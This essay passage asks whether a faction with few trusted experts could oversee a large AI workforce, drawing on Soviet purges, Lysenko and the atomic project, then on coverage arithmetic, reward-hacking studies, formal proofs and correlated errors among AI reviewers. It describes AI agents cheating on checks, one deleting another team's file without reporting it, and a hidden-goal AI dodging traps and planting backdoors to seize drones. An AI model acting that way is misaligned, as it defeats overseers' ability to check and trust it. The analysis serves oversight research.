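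Roger Reese, a historian of the Soviet military, doubts that the purge explains the disasters of 1941. He estimates on HistoryNet that at most 12.5% of all officers were purged, where historians once thought it might have been half. By mid-1940, nearly a third of the officers who had lost both their party membership and their commission had regained them. He asks why anyone would purge his best officers, and notes that Zhukov, Konev and other successful wartime commanders survived. The formal models of loyalty offer an answer, but they can't show that Stalin reasoned that way.

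Reese blames much of the damage on the army's growth. It expanded from 1.3 million to 4.5 million men in four years, and by June 1941 half its officers had served for two years or less. About half of those commissioned in 1938–39 had trained for six months at most, whereas their predecessors had typically trained for four years. He still thinks the purge removed many competent officers and taught soldiers to suspect their commanders. Neither account separates the purge's share of the damage from the expansion's.

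The figures conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different groups. This purge spared seven officers in eight but removed 97 of 113 corps commanders. People able to judge a frontier AI system are more like the corps commanders, because they are few and take a long time to train.

Stalin also reversed some of the harm. At least 95 officers of general rank returned to service after being arrested and released, often in their old jobs. Konstantin Rokossovsky spent more than two years in prison, came out in 1940, commanded an army outside Moscow the following year and ended the war as a marshal. A faction that had imprisoned its AI researchers could also return them to work in an emergency, if it recognised the emergency. That may be harder than it was for Stalin, because the German invasion was obvious.

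### Lysenko and the judging of evidence

Soviet biology is the closest historical parallel to a regime that can no longer tell good technical work from bad. Gordin, Grunden and colleagues (2003) compare campaigns for politically acceptable science in the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany, wartime Japan, Cold War America and Mao's China. Such campaigns often began by purging scientists and institutions deemed unacceptable. In Soviet genetics, the purge removed the people who could have said that the favoured results were wrong.

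Trofim Lysenko was an agronomist who rejected genetics and believed that crops could acquire useful traits from their surroundings and pass them on. He became famous for chilling moistened seed so that winter wheat could be sown in spring. The method worked, but his claims about harvests came largely from questionnaires filled in by collective farms, which had no proper control plots and whose managers had good reason to report success. Geneticists objected, including the most eminent of them, Nikolai Vavilov, who had built one of the world's great seed collections and had at first encouraged Lysenko. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943.

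In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy that the party's Central Committee had approved his report. Historians later found in the archives that Stalin had edited it himself. Universities then dismissed geneticists, withdrew textbooks and destroyed laboratory stocks of fruit flies. Publishing a contrary result now meant opposing the party, so the number of published contrary results no longer indicated whether Lysenko was right.

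Lysenko's influence lasted until Nikita Khrushchev, his second patron, fell from power in 1964. The following year a commission from the Academy of Sciences examined the records of his experimental farm and found that they did not support his claims about his dairy cows. This was ordinary work that competent people could have done at almost any time in the previous thirty years if the regime had let them and believed them.

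It is hard to say how much Lysenko reduced Soviet food production, because collectivisation, war and drought affected harvests at the same time. This uncertainty also protected him, since loyal officials could always blame a poor harvest on something else. If an AI system behaved well on most days and strangely on a few, its defenders could similarly blame the strange behaviour on something other than the system.

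The parallel would be weaker if the faction had no theory of AI that its engineers must profess. But the faction would still want to hear that its AI is loyal, and an engineer who reported otherwise would be saying that the leader had made a terrible mistake.

### Good work from people Stalin did not trust

In August 1945 Stalin put Lavrenty Beria, his secret police chief, in charge of building an atomic bomb. Beria knew no physics. He suspected that his physicists might mislead him and that the Americans might have planted the intelligence his spies were sending. The physicists worked under guard in closed towns, among informers. They exploded their first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and sooner than American intelligence had expected. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the standard history. It relies heavily on participants' memoirs because much of the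 archive was still closed.

The prison design bureaus went further, since their staff were convicts. The police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937 and set him to work in a Moscow bureau with other imprisoned engineers. They designed the Tu-2, one of the best Soviet bombers of the war, and another prisoner, Vladimir Petlyakov, led the design of the Pe-2. Sergei Korolev was held in a labour camp in Kolyma before joining Tupolev's group, and later led the design of the rocket that launched Sputnik. The geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky, whom the police had brought back from Berlin as a prisoner, studied the biological effects of radiation at a secret laboratory in the Urals while Lysenko was suppressing genetics outside.

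These successes are easy to overrate because the memoirs are by or about designers who survived. Georgy Langemak, who helped to develop the rockets later known as Katyushas, was shot in January 1938. According to VoxEU, 1.8% of Gulag inmates in 1939 had a college education, three times the share in the whole country, but most educated prisoners were never given design work. Nobody knows what Tupolev would have designed in those years as a free man. Still, the bombers flew and the bomb exploded, so it is wrong to say that a distrustful dictator cannot get first-rate technical work.

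Several conditions made this possible, the most important being that anyone could see whether the work had succeeded. Beria didn't need to understand an implosion to know that a test tower had vanished. The economist Nikolai Kondratiev had no such protection, because no comparable test could show whether a theory of business cycles was right. He kept producing research for several years in prison, as VoxEU recounts, but the regime executed him in 1938.

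The leaders could also compare Soviet work with foreign work. The first Soviet bomb followed the American plutonium design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had described in detail. Soviet physicists had devised a lighter and more powerful bomb, but the leadership wanted the copy first because the American design was known to work. Few of the scientists saw the intelligence, so Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, could check their independent results against it. Even after the explosion, Beria reportedly telephoned a physicist who had watched the American tests at Bikini to ask whether the Soviet one looked the same.

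Another memory from the project shows that suspicious laymen who knew almost nothing could still check an expert's answers for themselves. The physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov recalled that a group of officials and generals found him coating a piece of plutonium and asked how he knew it was plutonium, since somebody might have swapped it for iron. He held it to a radiation counter, which crackled. They suggested that only the surface might be radioactive, so he told them to feel how warm it was. When one of them said that iron could be heated too, he invited them to sit there until morning and see whether it cooled, but they left.

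Physicists also had protection from ideologues. Early in 1949, Soviet officials were preparing a conference that might have done to relativity and quantum mechanics what Lysenko had done to genetics, but they called it off. According to a secondhand account, which may be embellished, Kurchatov warned Beria that giving up those theories would mean giving up the bomb, and Stalin decided to leave the physicists in peace because he could always shoot them later. Physics also fared better than biology in Nazi Germany, where, according to Waldinger, most historians agree that the "German Physics" movement had little effect on physicists' work.

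Finally, surveillance made disloyalty difficult, and many of the scientists were not disloyal anyway. Millions of Soviet citizens had just died in a war, and a number of the physicists sincerely wanted their country to have the bomb. Stalin also rewarded them well, with prizes, cars and country houses. The scientists therefore worked out of patriotism and for material reward as well as out of fear.

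### A bomb test and a safety report

Some of these conditions would hold for a faction. It could watch its engineers more closely than Beria watched his, isolate them and pay them lavishly. A sensible faction could also forbid its ideologues to interfere. This might well be enough to build AI, because a faction can see whether a new model writes better software or flies a drone more accurately, just as Stalin could see whether a bomber flew.

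Checking a model for hidden goals is harder to verify than building a bomb. A successful test shows that a bomb works, but a clean safety report may mean that the model had no fault, that the checker missed one, or that he never looked. Foreign comparisons also help less. A faction with the world's most capable AI has no better system to copy, and a rival's test results describe only the rival's system. The faction could compare a new model with its own older ones, but the new model might be the first able to hide something.

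Suppose one system in ten has a serious hidden fault, and a diligent checker finds such faults half the time. He will report that 95% of systems are clean, while a checker who does no work will report that all of them are. After twenty systems, the diligent checker has a 36% chance of having found nothing, so a ruler who punishes people for finding nothing will often punish diligent checkers. Even a diligent checker's clean report lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to about 5%. Beria did not have this problem with his physicists, because there would have been no explosion if they had done no work for four years.

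The faction could plant faults to get a visible result from checking. If it gave the checkers twenty systems with defects it had secretly planted, a diligent checker would almost certainly find several, while an idle one would find none. Checkers who could not tell planted faults from real ones would also have to report both. This seems to be the faction's best option, and it could make forced labour much more useful for checking than the comparison with the bomb suggests.

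Testing checkers with planted faults has two weaknesses. Someone skilled and trusted has to plant the faults, although this takes far fewer people than checking everything. More seriously, success shows only that the checkers can find the kinds of faults someone thought to plant. An AI that conceals its goals because it has worked out that doing so helps it may behave unlike any of the planted examples. The generals could keep asking for tests of the plutonium until they had no doubts left, because plutonium cannot detect a test and change its behaviour in response, as an AI might.

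### Whether coerced experts would report what they found

An expert working under threat may be skilled enough to find a fault but choose not to report it. The faction could take some encouragement from the case of Boris Vannikov, who ran Soviet arms production and was arrested in June 1941. When Germany invaded a few weeks later, Stalin had him write recommendations on wartime production from his cell, then released him and later made him one of the heads of the Soviet atomic bomb project. Vannikov had good reason to hate the regime, but he apparently gave it his best advice because he did not want Germany to win.

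A closer case is that of Lev Kopelev, a philologist held at the Marfino prison laboratory near Moscow. According to his memoirs, the police asked him to identify a man who had telephoned the American embassy to warn it about a Soviet atomic spy. Kopelev compared recordings of the caller with those of several suspects and picked one suspect. The police could not check his judgement the way they could test a machine. He helped willingly because he was still a convinced communist and thought the caller was a traitor. Had he sympathised with the caller, he could have said that the recordings were too poor to judge without anyone knowing he was lying.

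Both men shared an aim with the regime that had imprisoned them, just as a hostile engineer would share the faction's interest in preventing an AI takeover. If he reported real signs of one, it would be the warning the faction most needed, but the faction might not believe him. It would know that he had a motive to invent such warnings, because the faction would be easier to overthrow if it switched off its AI in alarm.

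Fear of blame would make experts less candid. Zakharov and Sonin note that Stalin's police could interpret any operational error as deliberate sabotage. Under rules like those, a defect that an engineer finds in a system he helped build could be used as evidence against him. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the country's leading physicists, complained to Stalin in 1945 that Beria was like a conductor who could not read the score. Kapitsa was not killed, but he soon lost his institute, and other scientists could take that as a warning.

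The reward also differs. Tupolev could earn his freedom by working on an aircraft, and the regime released him in 1941. A prisoner who checks AI models can't earn release this way, because the next model will need checking too, and becoming indispensable gives his jailers a reason to keep him.

The faction could instead try paying experts to be candid, with a bounty for each real fault they report. Although checkers can rarely demonstrate that a system has no faults, they can often demonstrate one that exists, for example by typing a command that makes a drone ignore its orders. Bounties would work fairly well for such faults, as long as nobody outside offered more and the engineers did not create faults to report. They would work less well for a suspicion that a model is only pretending to be loyal, which may rest on a pattern of odd results that a layman cannot assess.

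Another method is to give the same system to two isolated teams and punish either one for missing something the other reports. Silence would then be risky even for people who hate the regime, because neither team would know what the other had found. Both teams would also be pushed to report every oddity, since they would be punished less for a false alarm than for an omission. With enough prisoners and money, a faction could probably employ hundreds of able people it does not trust, which weakens the claim that it would have only a few dozen people to examine its AI. It would still need someone it trusts to decide which team is right when they disagree.

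## How much AI work a few dozen people can check

A faction that pays or forces experts to help might have hundreds of checkers instead of a few dozen. But a large AI workforce could produce so much that even ten thousand people could read only a small fraction of it. However, a small sample of its work can reveal a lot about an AI system, and computers can check some kinds of work without anyone reading it.

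### Coverage and the chance of finding a fault

It is easiest to measure the output of an AI workforce in hours, where one hour means whatever a person would take an hour to produce. If *N* copies run around the clock at *v* times human speed, they produce *N* × *v* × 24 hours of work a day. Suppose *R* checkers each work *h* hours a day and read *s* times faster than a person could have produced the work. They get through *R* × *h* × *s* hours of it. Their coverage of the output is therefore

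*f* = (*R* × *h* × *s*) / (*N* × *v* × 24).

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast written as a story. In its September 2027, the leading American company runs 300,000 copies of its best model at about 50 times human speed, so they do 360 million human-hours of work a day. Fifty checkers who work eight hours a day and read ten times faster than a person could write would check 4,000 of those hours a day. That is about 1 part in 90,000, so they would need almost 250 years to read one day's output.

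Suppose the work contains *k* faults, scattered at random, and the checkers recognise every fault they read. They miss any particular fault with probability 1 − *f*, so they catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

| Checkers | Coverage | Faults needed for an even chance of catching one | Faults needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 90,000 | 62,000 | 270,000 |
| 250 | 1 in 18,000 | 12,500 | 54,000 |
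| 10,000 | 1 in 450 | 310 | 1,350 |

Kokotajlo, writing for AI Futures Project, expects a few dozen people to judge the AI in a secret project, which is close to the number in the first row. The last row is the smallest number of outside researchers he would let in.

These figures are illustrative, and each input could be badly wrong. With a hundredth as many copies, fifty checkers would cover 1 part in 900. Reading speed, *s*, is also a guess. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to double-check what an earlier model does in one day. If that means one copy running at 30 times human speed and four eight-hour days of checking, *s* is about 22, and coverage with the original number of copies rises from 1 part in 90,000 to 1 in 40,000. On difficult work, *s* could fall below one, because some arguments take longer to follow than to write.

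The checkers could also ignore most of the output, since much of what an AI workforce produces is failed experiments and discarded drafts. If only one hour in a thousand went into something the faction used, checkers who read nothing else would cover 1 part in 90 of that work. But the first sign of a hidden goal might be in reasoning that nobody kept.

Any government with this much AI would face the same shortage, though less acutely. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the size of the field since 2022, estimated in September 2025 that about 600 people worldwide worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy and other non-technical work. The numbers have probably grown since. A government that enlisted 600 people could check 1 hour of AI work in every 7,500, and it could train thousands of engineers and scientists to join them. With ten thousand people, it could check 1 hour in every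 450. A faction whose distrust of experts limited it to fifty people could check only 1/200 as much.

### What a small sample can reveal

When an AI system commits a fault often, the checkers' chance of seeing it depends on how many pieces of work they examine and hardly at all on the total. Pollsters can likewise learn how a country will vote by asking a thousand people, whatever the country's size. Copies of a model also share its dispositions, so a habit that shows up in a few of them is probably present in all.

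One common fault is reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to pass an automated check without doing the task properly. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of attempts at ordinary tasks in which each of 20 models cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios, and that cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

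OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), also gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate. The table shows, for three of these models, the chance that a random sample of 100 runs would reveal cheating if the model cheated at the same rate while working for the faction.

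| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance if the checker recognises every cheat | Chance if the checker recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 55% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 98% | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | over 99% | 98% |

Fifty people could read a sample of a hundred long AI runs in three days. Meta assembled HackBench, a set of 169 recorded runs by AI research agents, to test whether AI models can spot cheating. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that the median run is more than a million characters long. Reading one that long at 250 words a minute takes about eleven hours, and each of the fifty would have two to read.

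Recognising the cheating is harder than finding time to check for it. Runs in HackBench average 264 commands, and typically only one of them is a cheat. To spot it, a checker must understand both the research task and how the test scores it. The best AI model scored only 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms.

Careless checking can make a common fault look rare. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites an audit by the American standards agency NIST that found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a set of hacking challenges, and another study that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis's own team audited 1,518 runs one by one and found cheating in 37.1% of the successes when models had no special instruction against it. The three audits covered different models and did not all count the same thing, which explains part of the gap. But if a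 faction's checks had a similar gap, a hurried checker could report that a system was almost always honest when it cheated in a third of its successes.

A sample of this kind is unlikely to catch a fault that the AI commits only a few times. If a misaligned system needed only ten hidden backdoors to take over the faction's drones, fifty people reading at random would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of catching one. The checkers would have to hope that the common faults were a sign of the rare ones.

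Cheating on low-stakes tasks may be a warning about settings where more is at stake, a view quoted in the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A faction that found its AI cheating in half its runs would therefore have good reason to keep it away from weapons. A low rate is less informative, because a deceptively misaligned system has a reason to behave well on small tasks and so might get one of the best scores in the table.

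### Choosing what to check

The obvious way to look for rare faults is targeted checking, in which checkers focus on work where a fault is most likely or would do the most damage, instead of reading at random. Almost any AI workforce produces a lot of work that could do little harm, such as translations of old tax forms. A small part of its work affects who can command the drones, how the next model is trained, or whether the off switch works.

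If the sensitive part is one ten-thousandth of the total, it comes to 36,000 hours of work a day, and fifty checkers who read nothing else can cover a ninth of it. They have an 11% chance of catching a single fault there. They have an even chance of catching at least one if the sensitive part contains six faults, whereas checkers reading at random would need 62,000 faults across all the work for the same chance. By this arithmetic, good targeting helps the faction far more than recruiting thousands of extra people would.

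The checkers can't read all the work to find out which parts are sensitive. Simple rules would sort some of it. Ordinary software can flag every change to certain files or every request for access to the drones, and a programmer can read such rules in an afternoon. But these rules miss many of the connections between pieces of software. A harmless-looking library for compressing images might also run on the drones, and an AI system trying to gain access to them would target that library rather than a file that people were watching. The faction could ask AI to judge what is sensitive, but the quality of its checking would then depend on the AI it is trying to check.

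The faction can make sorting easier by limiting what the AI can reach. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents each worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, without internet access. The agents could reach the outside only through a gateway that passed on their requests, so guards could concentrate on what goes through it. This setup suits mathematics better than government, though, because an AI workforce that runs a country has to send orders to thousands of offices and machines.

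A checker who finds one cheating agent should also check the agents next to it, because they are more likely to be cheating too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another, in 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. But clustered faults are also easier to miss altogether, because a random sample can land between the clusters, so the formula for *k* scattered faults is too optimistic for them.

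Vaid also found that most agents copied a cheat from their shared record even when it was labeled as rejected. To stop a cheat from spreading, a faction that caught it would have to remove it from everything the other agents could see.

Another kind of targeting is to set traps. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds opportunities to cheat into coding tasks so that a program can tell when an agent takes one. Efroni did this because human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable. Nobody has to read the runs, so a faction could set millions of traps as easily as a hundred. The traps would work well against a system that cheats whenever it can, but a system that suspects a trap can leave it alone and wait for an opportunity that looks too important for anyone to have staged.

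### The load on human reviewers today

No organisation is known to run AI on the scale described in *AI 2027*, but software companies already produce code faster than their staff can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. By April 2026 the company had roughly reached that target, and AI had written about 90% of the changes.

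The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to deal with. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The share of changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%, largely because the number of changes grew while reviewers wrote about as many comments as before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. Coverage by the broadest measure therefore held up better than careful attention did.

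None of this did visible harm. Developers were no more likely to undo a change after merging it, and fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. The measures would also miss a deliberately hidden backdoor, since developers don't usually undo a change that appears to work.

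This is only one company, and it is unusually enthusiastic about AI tools and sets no limit on spending on them. Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. Where there was no trace of AI, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes throughout the period. For developers who ran fleets of AI agents, the rate fell below 30%. Only about half of those developers' changes were reviewed in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the gap comes from differences between developers. For ordinary AI-written changes, the gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor.

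The software company could hire any reviewer it liked and had no reason to fear its own engineers. Its output only tripled, yet reviewers were soon approving much of the work without checking it carefully. A faction would start with fewer trustworthy people and a much bigger increase in output.

Mathematics has the most lopsided ratio of people to AI so far. In September 2026 Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. Martin reports that one researcher and dozens of agents produced its 13 million lines of code in 11 days. At one line a second for eight hours a day, the researcher would have needed about 450 working days to read it. Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents produced a shorter proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher directing them. An AI classifier checked every command before it ran, and another AI monitor reviewed every action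 afterwards.

### Running fewer or slower AIs

A faction worried about leaving AI work unchecked could run less AI. Fifty checkers reading at the assumed speed could keep up with 167 AI copies working at human speed. Because the copies never stop, they would do about as much work as 500 full-time employees, which is far too few to replace everyone who refuses to work for the faction.

Smaller cuts to the number of AI copies might slow the faction's research surprisingly little. *AI 2027* forecasts steeply diminishing returns to AI labour. At one point in its scenario, 200,000 copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times their speed, but the company's research goes only four times faster. Later, a shortage of computing power for experiments still limits its progress. Halving the number of copies would therefore slow research by much less than half, but it would raise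 coverage only from 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 45,000. Cuts deep enough for the checkers to keep up would leave the faction with almost no AI workforce.

It makes more sense for the faction to stop or delay only the design of new models, while its existing ones keep running the police and the ministries. Its checkers could then spend years studying the same few systems instead of starting again every few months with a more capable model. They would still read almost none of the daily output. If the faction has no serious rival, this policy looks sensible, and it weakens the argument that a shortage of checkers leads to disaster.

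A close rival would make slowing down much less attractive. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese project is two months behind the American one, and AI speeds up its research tenfold, compared with 25-fold in America. The American company could slow to tenfold without losing ground until Chinese models improved and sped up research there, but its lead would shrink if it went any slower. A faction that had seized power through superior AI would have more to fear from losing that advantage than an ordinary government would.

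Speed is also valuable for its own sake. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) offers a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price, so the company evidently expects some customers to pay for speed alone. A regime at risk of cyberattack by AI systems would need speed more urgently, because a defender who waits for a human to approve each response might lose before anyone has read the first alert. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that today's institutions are built on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough. It predicts that some institutions where AI agents outcompete people on speed or cost will end up with no people in them.

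The software company that He and colleagues studied was under no threat of attack and could have held changes back until someone had read them properly. Instead, it let AI tools do more of the reviewing, and late in the study period it began approving some changes automatically. Everyone there could see the drawbacks of waiting, while the benefit was a lower risk of problems that nobody had seen. A faction would face the same tradeoff every day, and only an unusually patient leader would keep choosing to wait.

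### Proofs that a computer can check

A faction could also require its AI to prove that its work is correct. Someone first writes a precise statement in a formal language, for example that a program will finish without a memory error on any input. The AI then writes a proof in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called a kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any breaks a rule.

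This avoids the problem of coverage, because the kernel checks the whole proof and the human checkers need not read any of it. It also avoids the problem of trust, because the kernel's result does not depend on who wrote the proof or why, so a valid proof from a treacherous AI is as good as one from a loyal AI. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the AI could write proofs largely by itself, since wrong ones failed the check. The process also uncovered a mistake in 30 pages of dense mathematics that people had written.

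Until recently, proofs about software took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that its model Claude, in a collaboration with a company called Theorem, proved security properties of 123 widely used software libraries. The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A person reading one line a second would need about 25 years of full-time work to read them. While writing the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier automated tests had missed, and prepared fixes for them.

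According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs built from the libraries, each of which feeds input to part of a library. They establish that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This holds in a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. The same statement could be true of a library that quietly altered the data passing through it.

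Someone therefore has to make sure the statement covers what matters. The researchers avoided much of this work by automatically converting existing tests into formal statements, but this works only where good tests already exist. Succinct found that writing the definitions and statements everything else relied on was harder than producing the proofs. AI can also exploit a weak statement. For example, if a programmer asks for a function that returns a sorted list but forgets to require that the list contain the original items, a function that always returns an empty list meets the requirement.

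The faction would also have to trust a few other things. For its project to verify Ethereum blockchain software, the Ethereum Foundation lists the logic and the kernel that implements it, the official description of the processor, and the tools that translate the real program into the language of the proof. A mistake in the software that interprets the statement could also lead the kernel to accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) says he routinely tells customers exactly what his company has verified, against which specification and on what assumptions, because it is tempting to simplify.

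Even so, this is a very good trade for a faction with few checkers. Fifty people could examine 239 statements in a week or two. The tools they would have to trust change slowly and already have expert users worldwide. For ordinary software, proofs could remove much of the burden that the coverage formula describes. The faction would need people who can write good specifications, but far fewer than it would need to read the code.

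The faction also wants to know whether its AI has hidden goals, but nobody knows how to write that as a statement a kernel can check. A neural network consists of billions of numbers, and there is no accepted definition of what it means for those numbers to contain a goal. Researchers could instead try to prove something about the model's behaviour, such as that it never misleads its users, but they would need a formal definition of misleading someone that covered every conversation the model might have. Claude's proofs avoid this problem because everyone agrees on what it means for a program to crash.

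Proofs can still help contain an AI whose goals are unknown. A faction could demand a proof that its drones accept only orders signed with the leader's key, or that the off switch cuts power to a data centre whatever the software there is doing. If the proofs model the hardware accurately, they would protect the faction from an AI that tried to get around these controls. But the drones could still accept a harmful order that the AI drafted and the leader signed, because the signature would be valid.

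## What AI reviewers catch and miss when they check other AI

A proof can show that a program will not crash, but it can't show that a draft law is wise or that a summary of a thousand police reports is fair. A faction with too few trusted people to check such work would rely on AI reviewers. AI reviewers already find more faults than people do in some kinds of work, but they tend to miss the same faults as each other, and often the same ones as the AI they are checking.

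### How AI review works

A typical arrangement has four steps:

1. A worker AI does a task, such as writing software or drafting a report.
2. One or more reviewer AIs read the result, list any problems and give a verdict, often with a level of confidence.
3. Software accepts the work if the reviewers are confident that it is sound. It returns faulty work to the worker and passes doubtful cases to a stronger AI, a panel of AIs or a person.
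4. Another AI summarises the results for the human in charge.

People are needed for only a few tasks. They decide what counts as a fault and write the reviewers' instructions, label examples with the right answers so that the organisation can measure how often the reviewers are wrong, and settle the disputes that the AI systems cannot. These tasks need not take much labour. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used three AI judges to decide whether a reviewer's comment matched a known bug. To test the judges, they labelled 40 cases by hand, and the judges' answers agreed almost perfectly with theirs.

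The third step is the weak point because only doubtful cases reach a person, so no person reviews the confident mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies this way of sorting cases, gives confident errors as a reason not to let any automated judge make consequential decisions alone. Sending more cases to a second AI may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), general-purpose language models repeated nearly all of a specialised judging model's confident errors.

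### Why a second reviewer may add little

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault only 1% of the time, so the second reviewer cuts the faults that get through by nine tenths. Correlated errors, meaning mistakes that two reviewers tend to make on the same items, undo much of this gain. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the faults and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

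*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

If two AI reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both would miss the same fault 6.4% of the time (0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09). Out of 10,000 faults, the pair would miss 640, compared with 1,000 for one reviewer and 100 for two independent reviewers.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
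|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Adding more AI reviewers helps little when their errors are strongly correlated. Statisticians estimate that a panel of *n* voters provides as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) independent voters, where *ρ* is the average correlation between two voters' errors. With a correlation of 0.6, a panel of any size is worth fewer than 1.7 independent voters.

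### How alike the mistakes are

In 2025 two teams showed that language models share many of their mistakes. One team, Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. (The 60% is a rate of agreement, not a correlation of 0.6.) Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or were more accurate.

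The team also used some models to judge others. A judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer that it would have given too. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked down right answers to questions that it got wrong. This underrating would matter for a faction that uses an old, trusted model to check a better one.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested whether AI judges favour models that make mistakes like their own. Nine judges marked answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The researchers then measured how much each judge's mistakes overlapped with each model's, beyond the overlap expected by chance given their accuracy. All nine judges gave higher marks to models with mistakes more like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.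 In one case, a large Alibaba model gave a smaller model from its own family 71% and a more accurate Meta model 67%.

Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They point out that people are likely to defer to AI more as its mistakes get harder to find, which is also when the mistakes overlap most. The study used multiple-choice questions and showed a correlation, not a cause, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends to reviewing long documents or code.

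Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The panel's votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges of the same ability. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so part of the disagreement with people may be a matter of opinion, but the panel was also worth only two votes on a test with clearer answers.

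Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to pick the better of two answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, close to the 0.6 in the calculation above. Two of these models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, which works out to about 5% of items instead of 0.6%.

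These later studies also change the advice a buyer of AI reviewers might draw from the earlier ones. Choosing a reviewer from a different company seems to help very little. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from another model family shared no fewer errors with the judge it was meant to complement. Choosing a reviewer with a different level of ability helped much more, since the correlation between a leading model and a small, weaker one was only 0.07.

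### When AI review does better than people

Voting makes poor use of a panel because the majority can overrule a member who is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Instead of voting, a panel looking for faults can report everything that any member finds.

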